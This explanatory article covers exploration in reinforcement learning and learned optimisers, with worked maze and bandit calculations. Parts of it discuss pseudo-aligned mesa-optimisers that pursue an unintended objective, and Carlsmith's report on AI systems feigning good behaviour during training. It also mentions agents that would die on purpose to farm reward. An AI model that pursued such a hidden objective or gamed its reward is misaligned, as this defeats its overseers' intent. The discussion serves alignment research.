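# Exploration in learned optimisers: within and across episodes, for the base objective or the mesa-objective

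## What are learned optimisers, mesa-objectives and exploration?

A learned optimiser is a trained model that itself searches or learns while it runs. Exploration is behaviour that gathers information, usually by giving something up, and it helps only if something later uses the information. Both topics arise in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions and so has to explore. If training has produced a learned optimiser, both the training process, which adjusts the model between runs, and the model itself, which adapts during a run, can use the information. The two processes may also serve different goals.

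### Reinforcement learning in a small maze

In this example, an agent stands at a junction between two corridors, each ten steps long. One corridor, chosen at random at the start of each run, ends in a door. A map in an alcove one step behind the junction shows what is at the end of each corridor. The agent sees only the squares next to it and remembers what it has seen during the run. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the door and 0 at every other step.

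One run from the junction to the door is an episode. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action. Here the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stated stretch of time, and researchers often discount later rewards so that a quick success counts for more than a slow one. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual formula for the return from step t:

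G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.99, a door ten steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a door thirty steps away is worth about 0.74.

An agent that ignores the map has to guess which corridor to take. It reaches the door in ten steps half the time and in thirty when it hits the dead end first, for an average return of 0.82. An agent that reads the map first always takes twelve steps, for a return of 0.89. So the best opening in this maze is to walk away from both corridors to read the map, even though the detour adds two steps that earn no reward.

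The network has to learn this through training. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm changes the weights a little in a direction that should raise the expected return. In policy-gradient methods the update is θ ← θ + η∇J(θ), where θ is the weights, J is the expected return and η is the step size. This makes actions that came before high returns more likely. But the algorithm can learn only from episodes that took place, and early in training the network can't yet use the map, so a visit to the alcove uses up two steps and brings no benefit. A greedy policy, one that always takes the action with the best estimated return, would therefore stop going there before the network had learned to use the map.

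Murphy describes a tradeoff between exploration and exploitation, in which some actions reliably yield high reward, while others may not but provide information about future gains. The crudest method is the ε-greedy rule, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated reward. Boltzmann exploration makes the choice depend on how close the estimates are. In Murphy's comparison, a Boltzmann policy choosing between two actions with estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 takes the seemingly worse one 45% of the time, but almost never does so when the estimates are 1 and 9. An ε-greedy policy with ε at 0.1 takes the worse action 5% of the time in both cases.

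Much of the theory uses a smaller problem than the maze, the multi-armed bandit. The agent chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates, and each pull changes what the agent knows but not the machines. Researchers usually measure performance by regret, the reward lost over a stated period compared with the best possible behaviour. In the maze, an agent that always guesses has a regret of about 0.06 per episode, or 64 over a thousand.

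### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

The vocabulary for learned optimisers comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through possible settings of the weights. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it keeps water in well, because its designer did the searching for a good shape. Good results therefore don't prove that a system is an optimiser, since the definition depends on its internal algorithm. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define", and other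 researchers have proposed rival definitions.

The maze agent's training involves one optimiser and may involve two. The base optimiser is the training process that adjusts the weights. The base objective is the criterion by which it selects models, here the expected return, which in effect means reaching the door soon. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, in which it represents several possible routes, scores each one and follows the best, then it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective by which it scores the routes is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta" because the second optimiser sits one level below the base optimiser.) A mesa-optimiser is the network that implements the search, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing it as a small agent inside the network. A network that doesn't search has no mesa-objective. The maze agent could be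 such a network and still reach every door, by a fixed habit of reading the map and turning to the side it shows.

Programmers write the base objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever internal objective happened to perform well in training, and this leaves room for a mismatch. The 2019 paper's own example is a maze task in which every door during training is red. Two objectives then fit the training data equally well:

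O_base = 1 if the agent reached a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reached something red, 0 otherwise

Rewards during training cannot favour one objective over the other. In a maze with a blue door and a red crate, though, the two objectives lead the agent to different targets. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser robustly aligned if its objective still agrees with the base objective in new settings, and pseudo-aligned if they agree only on past training data. An agent that walks past the blue door to the crate is as good at mazes as before, but it uses that skill to reach the wrong target. After training, the base objective has no further influence on its actions.

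They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures that pursue other things and sometimes choose not to have children. They offer the comparison as an illustration and don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

A third notion, the behavioural objective, is easily confused with the mesa-objective. It is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise, or more formally, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour) would recover. Any object trivially has a behavioural objective; a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The mesa-objective is the one the network's internal search actually uses. Someone who watched the maze agent only among red doors could not tell whether its objective was to reach doors or to reach red things, however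 long they watched. This is a particular problem for studying exploration, because experiments mostly record behaviour. If the agent steps into the alcove, that is good evidence that it is looking for something, but poor evidence of what it is looking for.

### Two uses of "learned optimiser"

Researchers use "learned optimiser" to mean two different things. One is a network that learns or searches in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs, while its weights stay fixed. The standard example is RL², in which ordinary reinforcement learning trains a network with memory on many tasks until the network itself behaves like a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Two groups described such systems in 2016, and one argued that its network must contain its own learning procedure because it could solve very varied tasks without being retrained for each. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues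 considered this work the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimisers.

Learning in the activations need not involve any search. Suppose the door stays on the same side for several runs. The agent could keep a tally of where it found the door and turn that way next time, which would be learning without comparing plans. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) counts RL² as learned optimisation, and notes that the same phenomenon in language models is often called in-context learning. The post's main concern, however, is agents that have learned to search or plan. It describes the evidence for such agents as weak as of February 2023, because the only evidence was that some agents behaved as though they planned. So an experiment showing that a network adapts as it runs does not show that the network has a mesa-objective.

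The other kind of learned optimiser is a learned rule for updating another network's weights. Engineers normally use a hand-designed formula for this, such as the Adam optimiser. A learned update rule replaces the formula with a small neural network that takes in gradients and related statistics and outputs the change to each weight. *Celo* (2025) describes the standard two-level method for training such a rule. An inner loop uses the current rule to train a network on a sampled task, and an outer loop adjusts the rule according to how well that training went.

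Training a learned optimiser has recently come to require much less computation. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trained an update rule in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks of classifying 8×8-pixel images. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, roughly a million times larger than anything in the rule's own training. An earlier rule, VeLO, took 4,000 TPU-months to train and did not generalise past tasks of 600 million parameters. The new rule was also competitive with a well-tuned version of Adam at training agents on Atari games. These results are not due to the learned part alone, because the user still sets the step size and the full version adds a processing step from Muon, a hand-designed optimiser.

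In the 2019 paper's terms, a learned update rule is a product of meta-optimisation, because the outer loop's task is optimisation itself. Mesa-optimisation happens when the task is something else, such as getting through a maze, and the model develops an internal search because it helps with that task. The two can occur together. A learned rule could replace the base optimiser in training the maze agent, perhaps shaping how the agent explores, and the agent could still turn out to be a mesa-optimiser. In discussions of mesa-objectives, "learned optimiser" on its own means the model that searches or learns as it runs.

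### Trials, incentivised episodes and the value of information

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), of which RL² is one form, trains a system on many tasks so that it learns each new task quickly. Its basic unit is the trial, a series of episodes on the same task through which the agent keeps its memory. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) also calls this a lifetime. If the door stays in the same place for a trial of five episodes, an agent that finds it in the first can walk straight to it in the other four. Some designs don't count the first episodes of a trial towards the score, so that the agent can explore freely during them.

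In the everyday sense, an episode is whatever unit the programmers call one. For questions about incentives, Carlsmith introduced the stricter notion of an "incentivised episode" in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training. It is the stretch of time whose results training directly pressures the model to optimise. If the weight updates depend on the return over all five runs through the maze, the incentivised episode is the whole trial. Researchers dispute where the boundary falls in practice, since some training methods favour behaviour whose benefits come only in a later "episode".

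The value of information is the expected gain, by a given objective, from learning something before acting. The map is worth about 0.08 by the door objective, or 0.06 after accounting for the two steps needed to fetch it. This value depends on the objective. If a red crate is visible from the junction, the map is worth nothing to an agent that seeks red things, but it is worth as much as before to anyone who wants the agent to reach the door.

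### Four ways to judge exploration

In within-episode exploration, the policy gathers information that it can still use in the same incentivised episode. Across-episode exploration is variation in behaviour between incentivised episodes, which is useful because training later updates the weights on the resulting data. Either kind can look good or bad depending on whether we judge it by the base objective or the mesa-objective. The question of how to assess these four combinations comes from an online forum exchange in 2019 and 2020 between the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah.

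The table applies it to the maze, for an agent whose mesa-objective is to reach red things. If every door is red and nothing else is, each episode gets the same score under both objectives, so three of the examples include a blue door or a red crate.

| | By the base objective (reach a door) | By the mesa-objective (reach something red) |
|---|---|---|
| Within an episode | The agent reads the map and reaches the door in 12 steps, where guessing takes 20 on average. | With a blue door down one corridor and a red crate down the other, the agent reads the map and walks to the crate. |
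| Across episodes | A random turn during training takes the agent to a blue door, which pays 1, and the next weight update makes it likelier to head for doors of any colour. | Random steps into the alcove lead to weight updates that make map-reading a habit, and the agent then finds red crates sooner. |

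## Who does the exploring within an episode, and who does it across episodes?

In his exchange with Hubinger, Shah divided exploration according to what carries it out. He considered an agent trained on a range of environments, like the maze agent when the door changes sides between runs. Across episodes, he claimed, a human-designed algorithm explores by collecting runs that go to different parts of the environment to find out where the reward is. Within an episode, the policy explores by working out which environment it is in, so that it can adapt its behaviour for the rest of the run. If he is right, a mesa-optimiser could shape only the exploration within an episode. It might read a map for its own purposes, but it could not influence the exploration algorithm that engineers wrote and attached from outside.

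Shah's example of the policy exploring was OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. The game includes Roshan, a powerful neutral creature who stays in one place. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the agents were too weak to kill him early in training, and by the time they were stronger they would already have learned never to go near him. So the engineers set his health at random in each training game, between zero and full, which sometimes made him very easy to kill. According to Shah, the agents then began going to check how much health he had in the current game. The paper's appendix on exploration describes the randomisation but not the checking, so the evidence for this behaviour is Shah's statement.

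OpenAI randomised Roshan's health to help the training algorithm, by making the agents more likely to stumble on a kill. This also gave the policy something to find out in every game. By looking at Roshan, the policy can learn whether an attack is worth trying and act on that in the same game, with the same weights. Ordinary training on the return can teach this habit if games in which the agents look first tend to go better. Shah added that this happens in any partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a task in which the agent sees only part of the true situation, if the starting state is random. That claim is a little too broad, because knowing the hidden fact also has to raise the return by more than discovering it lowers the return.

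### Random draws from outside the network

The ε-greedy rule is the clearest example of designed exploration. Suppose the maze agent can move in four directions and ε is 0.1. On average, a random number generator picks the direction on one step in ten, so each direction has a 2.5% chance per step of being picked at random. If the generator sends the agent into the alcove, the network played no part in that decision. The training algorithm uses the result later, when it uses the recorded episode to adjust the network's weights.

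With this rule, the agent easily finds nearby things but almost never finds distant ones. If the alcove lay five steps back, and the network preferred some other direction at every step, the generator would have to pick the right direction five times in a row, which has a probability of 0.025⁵, or about one in a hundred million.

Boltzmann exploration replaces the even draw with a weighted one:

π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a) / T)

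Here π(a) is the probability of taking action a, Q(a) is the estimated return from it, and T is a "temperature" that the engineers choose. The estimates affect the probabilities, but the formula has no term for what the agent would learn from trying an action. An action that looks slightly worse than the best one gets the same share of attempts whether the agent has tried it once or a million times. Hubinger also thought that Boltzmann exploration was better than ε-greedy, because the agent's estimates guide it, but still essentially random jitter on top of the policy. The designers' formula and a random draw select the unusual action, and the next weight update uses the result.

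A random step can also help the policy within the same episode. If a network with memory lands in the alcove by chance, it sees the map and may be able to use it a few steps later. In that case the designed rule chose the action and the policy used the information, so we need to ask about the two separately.

### The entropy bonus, where designed and learned exploration overlap

OpenAI trained its Dota agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method. A policy trained this way needs no separate exploration rule. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the program draws an action from those probabilities. Training tends to push the probabilities towards certainty, and it can do so before the agent has found a good strategy. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra term in the training objective that rewards the network for keeping its options open.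 Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

S(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

With two actions, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. OpenAI added c·S to its objective, where S is the entropy and c is a coefficient that the engineers set by hand and lowered during long runs. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a coefficient of 0.01 worked best in tests of early training. Smaller values made exploring harder, and larger ones did much worse because the actions became too random. Without this entropy bonus, the agents still learned, but less well.

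Hubinger called exploration of this sort "entirely learned", while Shah put entropy bonuses in the same class as ε-greedy. Each is partly right, as a calculation for the maze helps to show. At the junction, the network chooses whether to guess a corridor or visit the alcove first. If it can't yet use the map, a visit wastes two steps and lowers the average return from 0.822 to 0.806. For an isolated choice like this one, the Boltzmann probabilities at temperature c maximise the expected return plus the entropy bonus c·S. At c = 0.01, the network that maximises this sum visits the alcove 16% of the time, even though each visit lowers its average return. Once the network has learned to use the map, a visit raises the return to 0.886, and the same formula gives a 99.8% probability of visiting.

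Hubinger is right about where the behaviour is stored, because the 16% is in the weights and one network both explores and exploits. With ε-greedy exploration, an engineer can set ε to zero and recover the underlying policy. The nearest equivalent here is to always take the most likely action, which removes the random draw but leaves weights that the bonus helped to shape. Hubinger thought that having one network do both made safety harder to check, because one can no longer assume that the policy is safe without exploration and then ask only whether random steps are safe.

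Shah is right about why the behaviour is there. This calculation does not depend on what the agent might learn from a visit. The network would go to the alcove 16% of the time even if the alcove were empty, and would still do so after a thousand fruitless visits. The engineers chose the bonus, its size and its schedule. The training algorithm benefits because it receives data from episodes in which the agent chose an action with a lower estimated value. Hubinger accepted Shah's distinction in his reply, saying he had been thinking mostly of online learning, in which a model keeps training while in use, so the deployed policy has to balance both forms of exploration.

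### Paying the agent for novelty

Random network distillation (RND) leaves more of the exploring to the policy. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, aimed it at games in which random actions seldom find any reward. One of these is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Their method adds a novelty bonus i to the game's own reward e at each step:

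r_t = e_t + i_t, with i_t = ‖f̂(x_t) − f(x_t)‖²

Here x is what the agent sees, and f is a target network with fixed random weights. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's past observations to reproduce the target's output. Its error falls on familiar scenes but stays high on unfamiliar ones, so the agent earns more reward in a new room than in an old one. Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, with zeros as the familiar scenes and another digit as the rare one. The predictor's error on new images of the rare digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

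In RND, the agent predicts the output of a random network rather than the next scene because some things in the world remain unpredictable. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the bonus is the agent's surprise at the next state, it falls only to the level of randomness in the world, even when the agent's model is perfect. An agent with such a bonus could sit for ever in front of a television showing static. RND's target network always gives the same output for the same input, so the predictor can in principle learn it. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes RND as a prominent exploration algorithm but points out that its bonus is hard to interpret. The bonus isn't a count of visits, and how quickly it fades depends on how the predictor is trained.

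With RND, the trained policy picks the unusual actions, and does so with some skill. Agents whose only reward was the novelty bonus consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. In one episode that Burda and colleagues describe, the agent passed through 17 rooms, collected keys and a sword, and opened two doors on its way to a torch it had never picked up before. The training process then uses this information to train the predictor on the new scenes and update the policy's weights according to the reward. Shah counted RND as human-designed exploration, which is accurate for the bonus, since engineers wrote it and networks outside the policy compute it, but less accurate for the route through the 17 rooms, which depended on skills that only the policy had.

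The timing of exploration doesn't show who is doing it either. *When should agents explore?* (2021) studies agents that switch between exploring and exploiting in the middle of an episode, which it calls "intra-episodic exploration". In one version, the exploring mode pursues an RND bonus. Despite the similar name, this differs from Shah's within-episode exploration because the designers supply the switch between modes, and the exploring need not help the agent in the episode where it occurs.

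Burda and colleagues stopped counting the game's own reward at "game over" but let the novelty bonus carry over into the next game. Otherwise an agent attempting a dangerous jump towards a secret room would risk losing all its future novelty bonus by dying, and might become too cautious. They didn't carry over the game's reward because the agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. When novelty was the only reward, agents whose bonus carried over found more rooms than agents whose bonus stopped, and one found 21. With the game's reward added, the carry-over still increased the number of rooms found, though by less, and made little difference to the average score.

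One training run can have two incentivised episodes of different lengths. The incentivised episode for points is a single game, while the one for novelty extends over several games, with later novelty counting for less. At a discount factor of 0.99, novelty a hundred steps ahead counts for 37% of its full value, and at 0.999 it counts for 90%, even if the agent dies in between.

### One trial under two descriptions

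Meta-RL moves the boundary further, because its trials join several episodes into one unit. The general training objective that Beck and colleagues give can be written, for a trial of H episodes of which the first K are free, as

J = E[G_{K+1} + … + G_H]

where G_k is the discounted return of the k-th episode and the average runs over tasks. A version of the maze with two routes and no map shows how this works in a trial of two episodes, with no free ones. The long way always takes twenty steps. The shortcut takes ten, but in half of all trials a locked gate blocks its far end. The agent then has to walk ten steps back and take the long way after all, for a total of forty. The gate stays open or locked for the whole trial. The discount factor is again 0.99 and starts afresh in each episode.

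| | First episode | Second episode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way both times | 0.818 | 0.818 | 1.636 |
| Shortcut first, gate open | 0.904 | 0.904 | 1.809 |
| Shortcut first, gate locked | 0.669 | 0.818 | 1.487 |
| Shortcut first, on average | 0.787 | 0.861 | 1.648 |

Trying the shortcut lowers return by 0.031 on average in the first episode and raises it by 0.043 in the second. The agent would count as exploring across episodes in a meta-RL paper that calls each walk to the door an episode, because it gives up some return in one episode to do better in the next.

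Beck and colleagues show that the same trial is a single episode of a larger POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the task (here, whether the gate is locked) and the agent's position in it. At each step the agent observes its position, its last action and its last reward. When the agent first reaches the door, it returns to the junction and the gate stays as it was. The larger episode ends when the agent reaches the door again, and only then does the program draw a new gate. Under this description, trying the shortcut is the same sort of act as reading the map or checking on Roshan. The policy gives something up to get information and uses it later in the same episode, without any change to its weights.

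Both descriptions are correct, but the second matches what training rewards, because the weight updates depend on the sum. By Shah's definition, this is therefore within-episode exploration. It would disappear if the engineers wiped the agent's memory after the first walk, because the agent couldn't use what it had found. It would also disappear if they scored each walk separately, because training would discourage the loss of 0.031 and the agent would learn to take the long way. An agent trained under either change would reach the gate only if some designed rule or bonus sent it there.

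Smaller choices also affect whether exploring is worthwhile. In RL², the discount carries over from one episode to the next instead of resetting. With that change, taking the long way scores 1.487 over the trial and trying the shortcut scores 1.469, so exploring no longer raises the total. If reward in the first episode doesn't count, trying the shortcut loses nothing and gains 0.043.

Exploration doesn't count as across-episode just because a weight update comes between gathering the information and using it. Another meta-RL method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), is a counterexample. In its simplest form, the agent plays one episode, a policy-gradient step changes its weights, and it plays a second episode with the new weights. An outer training loop scores the second episode and adjusts the agent's starting weights. The weight update carries information from the first episode to the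 second, yet the outer loop treats both as parts of one trial.

### Will the boundary last?

In reply to Hubinger, Alex Ray predicted that episode boundaries, which he called weak and permeable, would probably become obsolete at some point. Ray had worked on Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which agents have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. He said he held the prediction weakly, and his main reason for it was that humans learn and are generally intelligent without episode boundaries. He argued that as the boundaries fade, exploration within and across episodes will become the same thing. Hubinger agreed about the boundaries and conceded that he had perhaps relied too heavily on the distinction.

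Shah replied that the distinction was really about what gradient descent incentivises, not about episodes. In every deep reinforcement-learning algorithm he knew of, gradient descent incentivises exploration within episodes but not across them. If episodes disappear, one can still ask whether the outer optimiser (here called the base optimiser) incentivises a given piece of exploration. He suggested the name "inner exploration" for exploration that it incentivises and "outer exploration" for the rest.

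This test is better than counting episodes, but it needs refining. Gradient descent rewards randomness when there is an entropy bonus, and it rewards novelty-seeking under RND. Taken literally, the test would class both as inner exploration, although Shah had classed both as human-designed. His two statements are consistent if the test is applied to the original objective, before anyone adds a bonus to it. The return alone can reward a look at Roshan, but it penalises a visit to an alcove whose map the network can't yet read, so engineers have to add something to make such visits happen. Hubinger similarly said that, ordinarily, within-episode exploration comes naturally and across-episode exploration needs an explicit incentive.

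Carlsmith later separated two meanings of "episode" that this exchange had conflated. His "intuitive episode" is an everyday unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode depends on which consequences of an action can influence the weight updates. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, and it may be much shorter. It limits only the direct pressure from training, so a model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute windows could still come to want as many coins as possible over all time, because training wouldn't penalise it for caring about what happens after the ten minutes.

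Carlsmith describes an agent that each day can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The programmers call each day an episode, but if training teaches the agent to give, the incentivised episode is longer than a day. The agent could likewise explore for the next day's benefit, by finding out where the door is today and leaving a mark on the wall for tomorrow. Whether training encourages this depends on whether tomorrow's reward affects the updates to today's behaviour.

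Krueger and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with simple agents in 2020. By Carlsmith's account, plain policy-gradient training taught the agents to keep the reward, so the day was the incentivised episode. Q-learning, which trains a network or table to estimate the return of each action, gave mixed results. Of the five Q-learning agents whose results he reproduces, three learned to keep the reward and two learned to give it away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later days. Carlsmith calls his understanding of the reinforcement-learning details hazy, and the problems were very small, but the Q-learning result is a counterexample to the idea that an algorithm's stated horizon fixes its incentives.

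An additional layer of selection can have a similar effect. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, with ordinary training along the way. The engineers then keep the agent that does best in the last game. This selection would give some advantage to an agent that sacrificed early games to try out strategies, even though each game looks like an episode. The pressure from this selection would probably be weaker than the pressure from the weight updates within each game.

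## When does training teach an agent to explore, and when does it teach the opposite?

Training on the return teaches an agent to explore if the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it and the agent can use it. If either condition fails, the same training teaches the agent not to explore. A two-armed bandit is simple enough to show exactly where each condition stops holding.

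### A bandit with one unknown arm

The safe arm gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. The other arm gives 1 on every pull in 40% of tasks and 0 on every pull in the rest, so the agent can tell which kind it is from one pull. The agent gets T pulls on the same task and is trained to maximise the undiscounted total reward.

An agent that stays with the safe arm earns 0.6T. An agent that tries the unknown arm first earns 0.4 on average from that pull. It can then take the better arm every time, which pays 1 in 40% of tasks and 0.6 in the others, or 0.76 on average. Its expected total is

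0.4 + 0.76(T − 1) = 0.76T − 0.36

Exploring therefore earns 0.2 less than the safe arm on the first pull and 0.16 more on each later one. Over two pulls it earns 1.16, slightly less than the safe arm's 1.2, but over three it earns 1.92 against 1.8, and the advantage grows with each further pull.

A longer run also justifies trying an arm that is less likely to be good. If the unknown arm is good with probability b, trying it increases the expected total reward over T pulls when b exceeds 0.6/(0.4T + 0.6). That threshold is one in three for three pulls and 13% for ten.

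The meta-RL objective from Beck and colleagues allows K free episodes at the start of a trial, whose reward doesn't count. If each pull is an episode, the calculation above has K = 0. With K = 1 the first pull is free, and exploring is already worthwhile at T = 2, because the one pull that counts earns 0.76 instead of 0.6. Any chance that the unknown arm is good now justifies trying it. Beck and colleagues point out that a free period encourages risk-taking, but wastes training resources when the risks go badly.

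Working out the best strategy in general means treating what the agent believes as part of its situation. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process does this by pairing the ordinary state with a belief, a probability distribution over the tasks the agent might be in. Each action earns its expected reward under the current belief, and Bayes' rule then turns the result into a new belief. In the bandit there are only three possible beliefs about the unknown arm: a 40% chance that it is good, certainty that it is good and certainty that it is bad. If V_n(b) is the best expected total with n pulls left, then

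V_n(0.4) = max{ 0.6 + V_{n−1}(0.4), 0.4 + 0.4·V_{n−1}(1) + 0.6·V_{n−1}(0) }

The first term is the value of pulling the safe arm, which leaves the belief unchanged, and the second is the value of pulling the unknown arm. With three pulls left, they are 1.8 and 1.92. A policy that always chooses the arm with the larger value is Bayes-optimal, meaning no other policy does better on average over the given distribution of tasks.

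The formula contains no reward for information itself. A pull that changes the belief helps only if it leads to better choices later, and as Beck and colleagues stress, reducing every uncertainty is not optimal. With K = 0, their training objective matches that of the Bayes-adaptive problem. That problem is intractable to solve directly for all but the simplest tasks, because the number of possible beliefs grows so quickly. Meta-RL trains on sampled tasks instead.

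Training can discourage exploration for good reason. If the unknown arm were good in only 20% of the training tasks, an agent with three pulls should learn never to try it. But that habit could persist after the odds change. If the trained agent were moved to tasks where the unknown arm is good 90% of the time, it would still take the safe arm, and so would never see any evidence of the change.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as neutral to risk, since they respond only to the expected return, and neutral to ambiguity, since they treat a situation they know little about as if the odds were known. It then changes the meta-training procedure to make agents sensitive to both. Without a change like this, an agent that has learned its training objective perfectly will explore dangerous unknowns whenever the expected return justifies it.

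### How a recurrent network comes to explore

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave their agent memory with a recurrent network, which carries a "hidden state" from one step to the next throughout a trial. At each step the network receives the current observation, the last action, the resulting reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. Wang and colleagues described the same approach in the same month in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016).

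In the three-pull bandit, an untrained network pulls arms more or less at random, so some trials begin with the unknown arm. If that arm yields a reward of 1, repeating the pull earns more than switching, and if it yields 0, switching earns more than repeating. The hidden state differs between the two cases, so the weight updates can make a different next action more likely in each. Once the network chooses well after both results, trials that open with the unknown arm earn 1.92 on average, and the updates begin to make that opening more likely too. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the need to explore as implicit in the objective, because learning about the task quickly lets the network collect more reward in the rest of the trial.

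Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandits whose arms had random payout rates between 0 and 1. They compared it with the Gittins index, a rule that scores each arm by its estimated payout and the value of learning more about it. The rule is Bayes-optimal when the pulls continue forever and later rewards are discounted. The table gives the average total reward in three of their nine settings.

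| Arms and pulls | Random | Greedy | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With ten pulls, the greedy rule does about as well as the others, so a high score there is little evidence of exploration. Longer runs are more informative. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² scored about 59% of the way from the greedy rule to the Gittins rule. To find out why it fell short, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate recorded runs of the Gittins rule, and it matched that rule's score. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it.

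They saw a similar pattern in small random environments with ten states and five actions. Over ten episodes RL² earned 156.2, ahead of 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. Over a hundred it earned 1,913.7, behind the top score of 1,973.9. They attribute the early advantage to RL² having learned to stop exploring sooner than its rivals, since ten episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities in such an environment. In this case better training produced less exploration, which was appropriate for so few episodes.

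*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) summarises both 2016 papers in similar terms: recurrent meta-learners did almost as well as asymptotically optimal algorithms on simple tasks, and complex tasks were left for future work.

### Do the trained networks match the Bayes-optimal policy?

A good score doesn't prove that a network computes anything like a belief, so Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, examined behaviour, training and internal states together. They chose tasks whose optimal solution they could calculate: ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps. They trained ten recurrent networks on each kind of task.

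The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. For the bandits, the comparison used reward rather than actions, because a bandit can have several equally good policies. Separate training runs differed at first but all converged on the optimal behaviour, as an earlier theoretical paper had predicted. In one illustration, networks trained on 20 steps also performed about as well as the optimal agent over 30 steps.

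Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal states of the recurrent network and the optimal agent using an idea from computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed rule can translate the second machine's states into the first's, so that both then move through matching states and give the same outputs. For a bandit whose arms either give a reward or don't, the optimal agent needs to remember only the number of successes and failures on each arm. The researchers trained a small network to translate those counts into the recurrent network's hidden states, and another to translate back. The translated states led to nearly the same outputs, so the hidden state seems to hold the information that the optimal agent keeps.

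The match in states is weaker evidence than it looks, because the translated states often matched an untrained network's states about as well as a trained one's. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a random recurrent network already keeps a jumbled record of its inputs, which a good enough translator can decode. The match in outputs matters more because it shows that the trained network uses the record. Even so, the result does not show that the network is a mesa-optimiser, since keeping counts is not the same as searching.

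The match also depends on successful training. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that RL² mimics the Bayes-optimal policy if meta-learning has converged to its optimum. Meta-learning meets that condition on two-armed bandits with 20 pulls, but evidently did not in Duan and colleagues' runs with 50 arms.

### What happens without repetition, memory or credit

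In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) predicted that an agent with no novelty bonus or other incentive to explore would still do so under three conditions: the same task recurs, the agent remembers earlier episodes, and training credits actions for rewards in later episodes. They tested whether each condition was necessary by removing them one at a time.

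Their agent was Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, which they fine-tuned with deep Q-learning to estimate the value of each action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. After each episode the task changed with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average. The tasks were three-armed bandits and variants of Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole.

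The table gives the total reward per block, scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and an agent that knows the answer scores 1. The standard setting has a mean block length of 30, a memory of 1,024 tokens and a discount of 0.9 from one episode to the next. Each of the other rows changes one of these.

| Setting | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Mean block length 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
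| Mean block length 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Mean block length 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit for later episodes | no score given | 0.408 |

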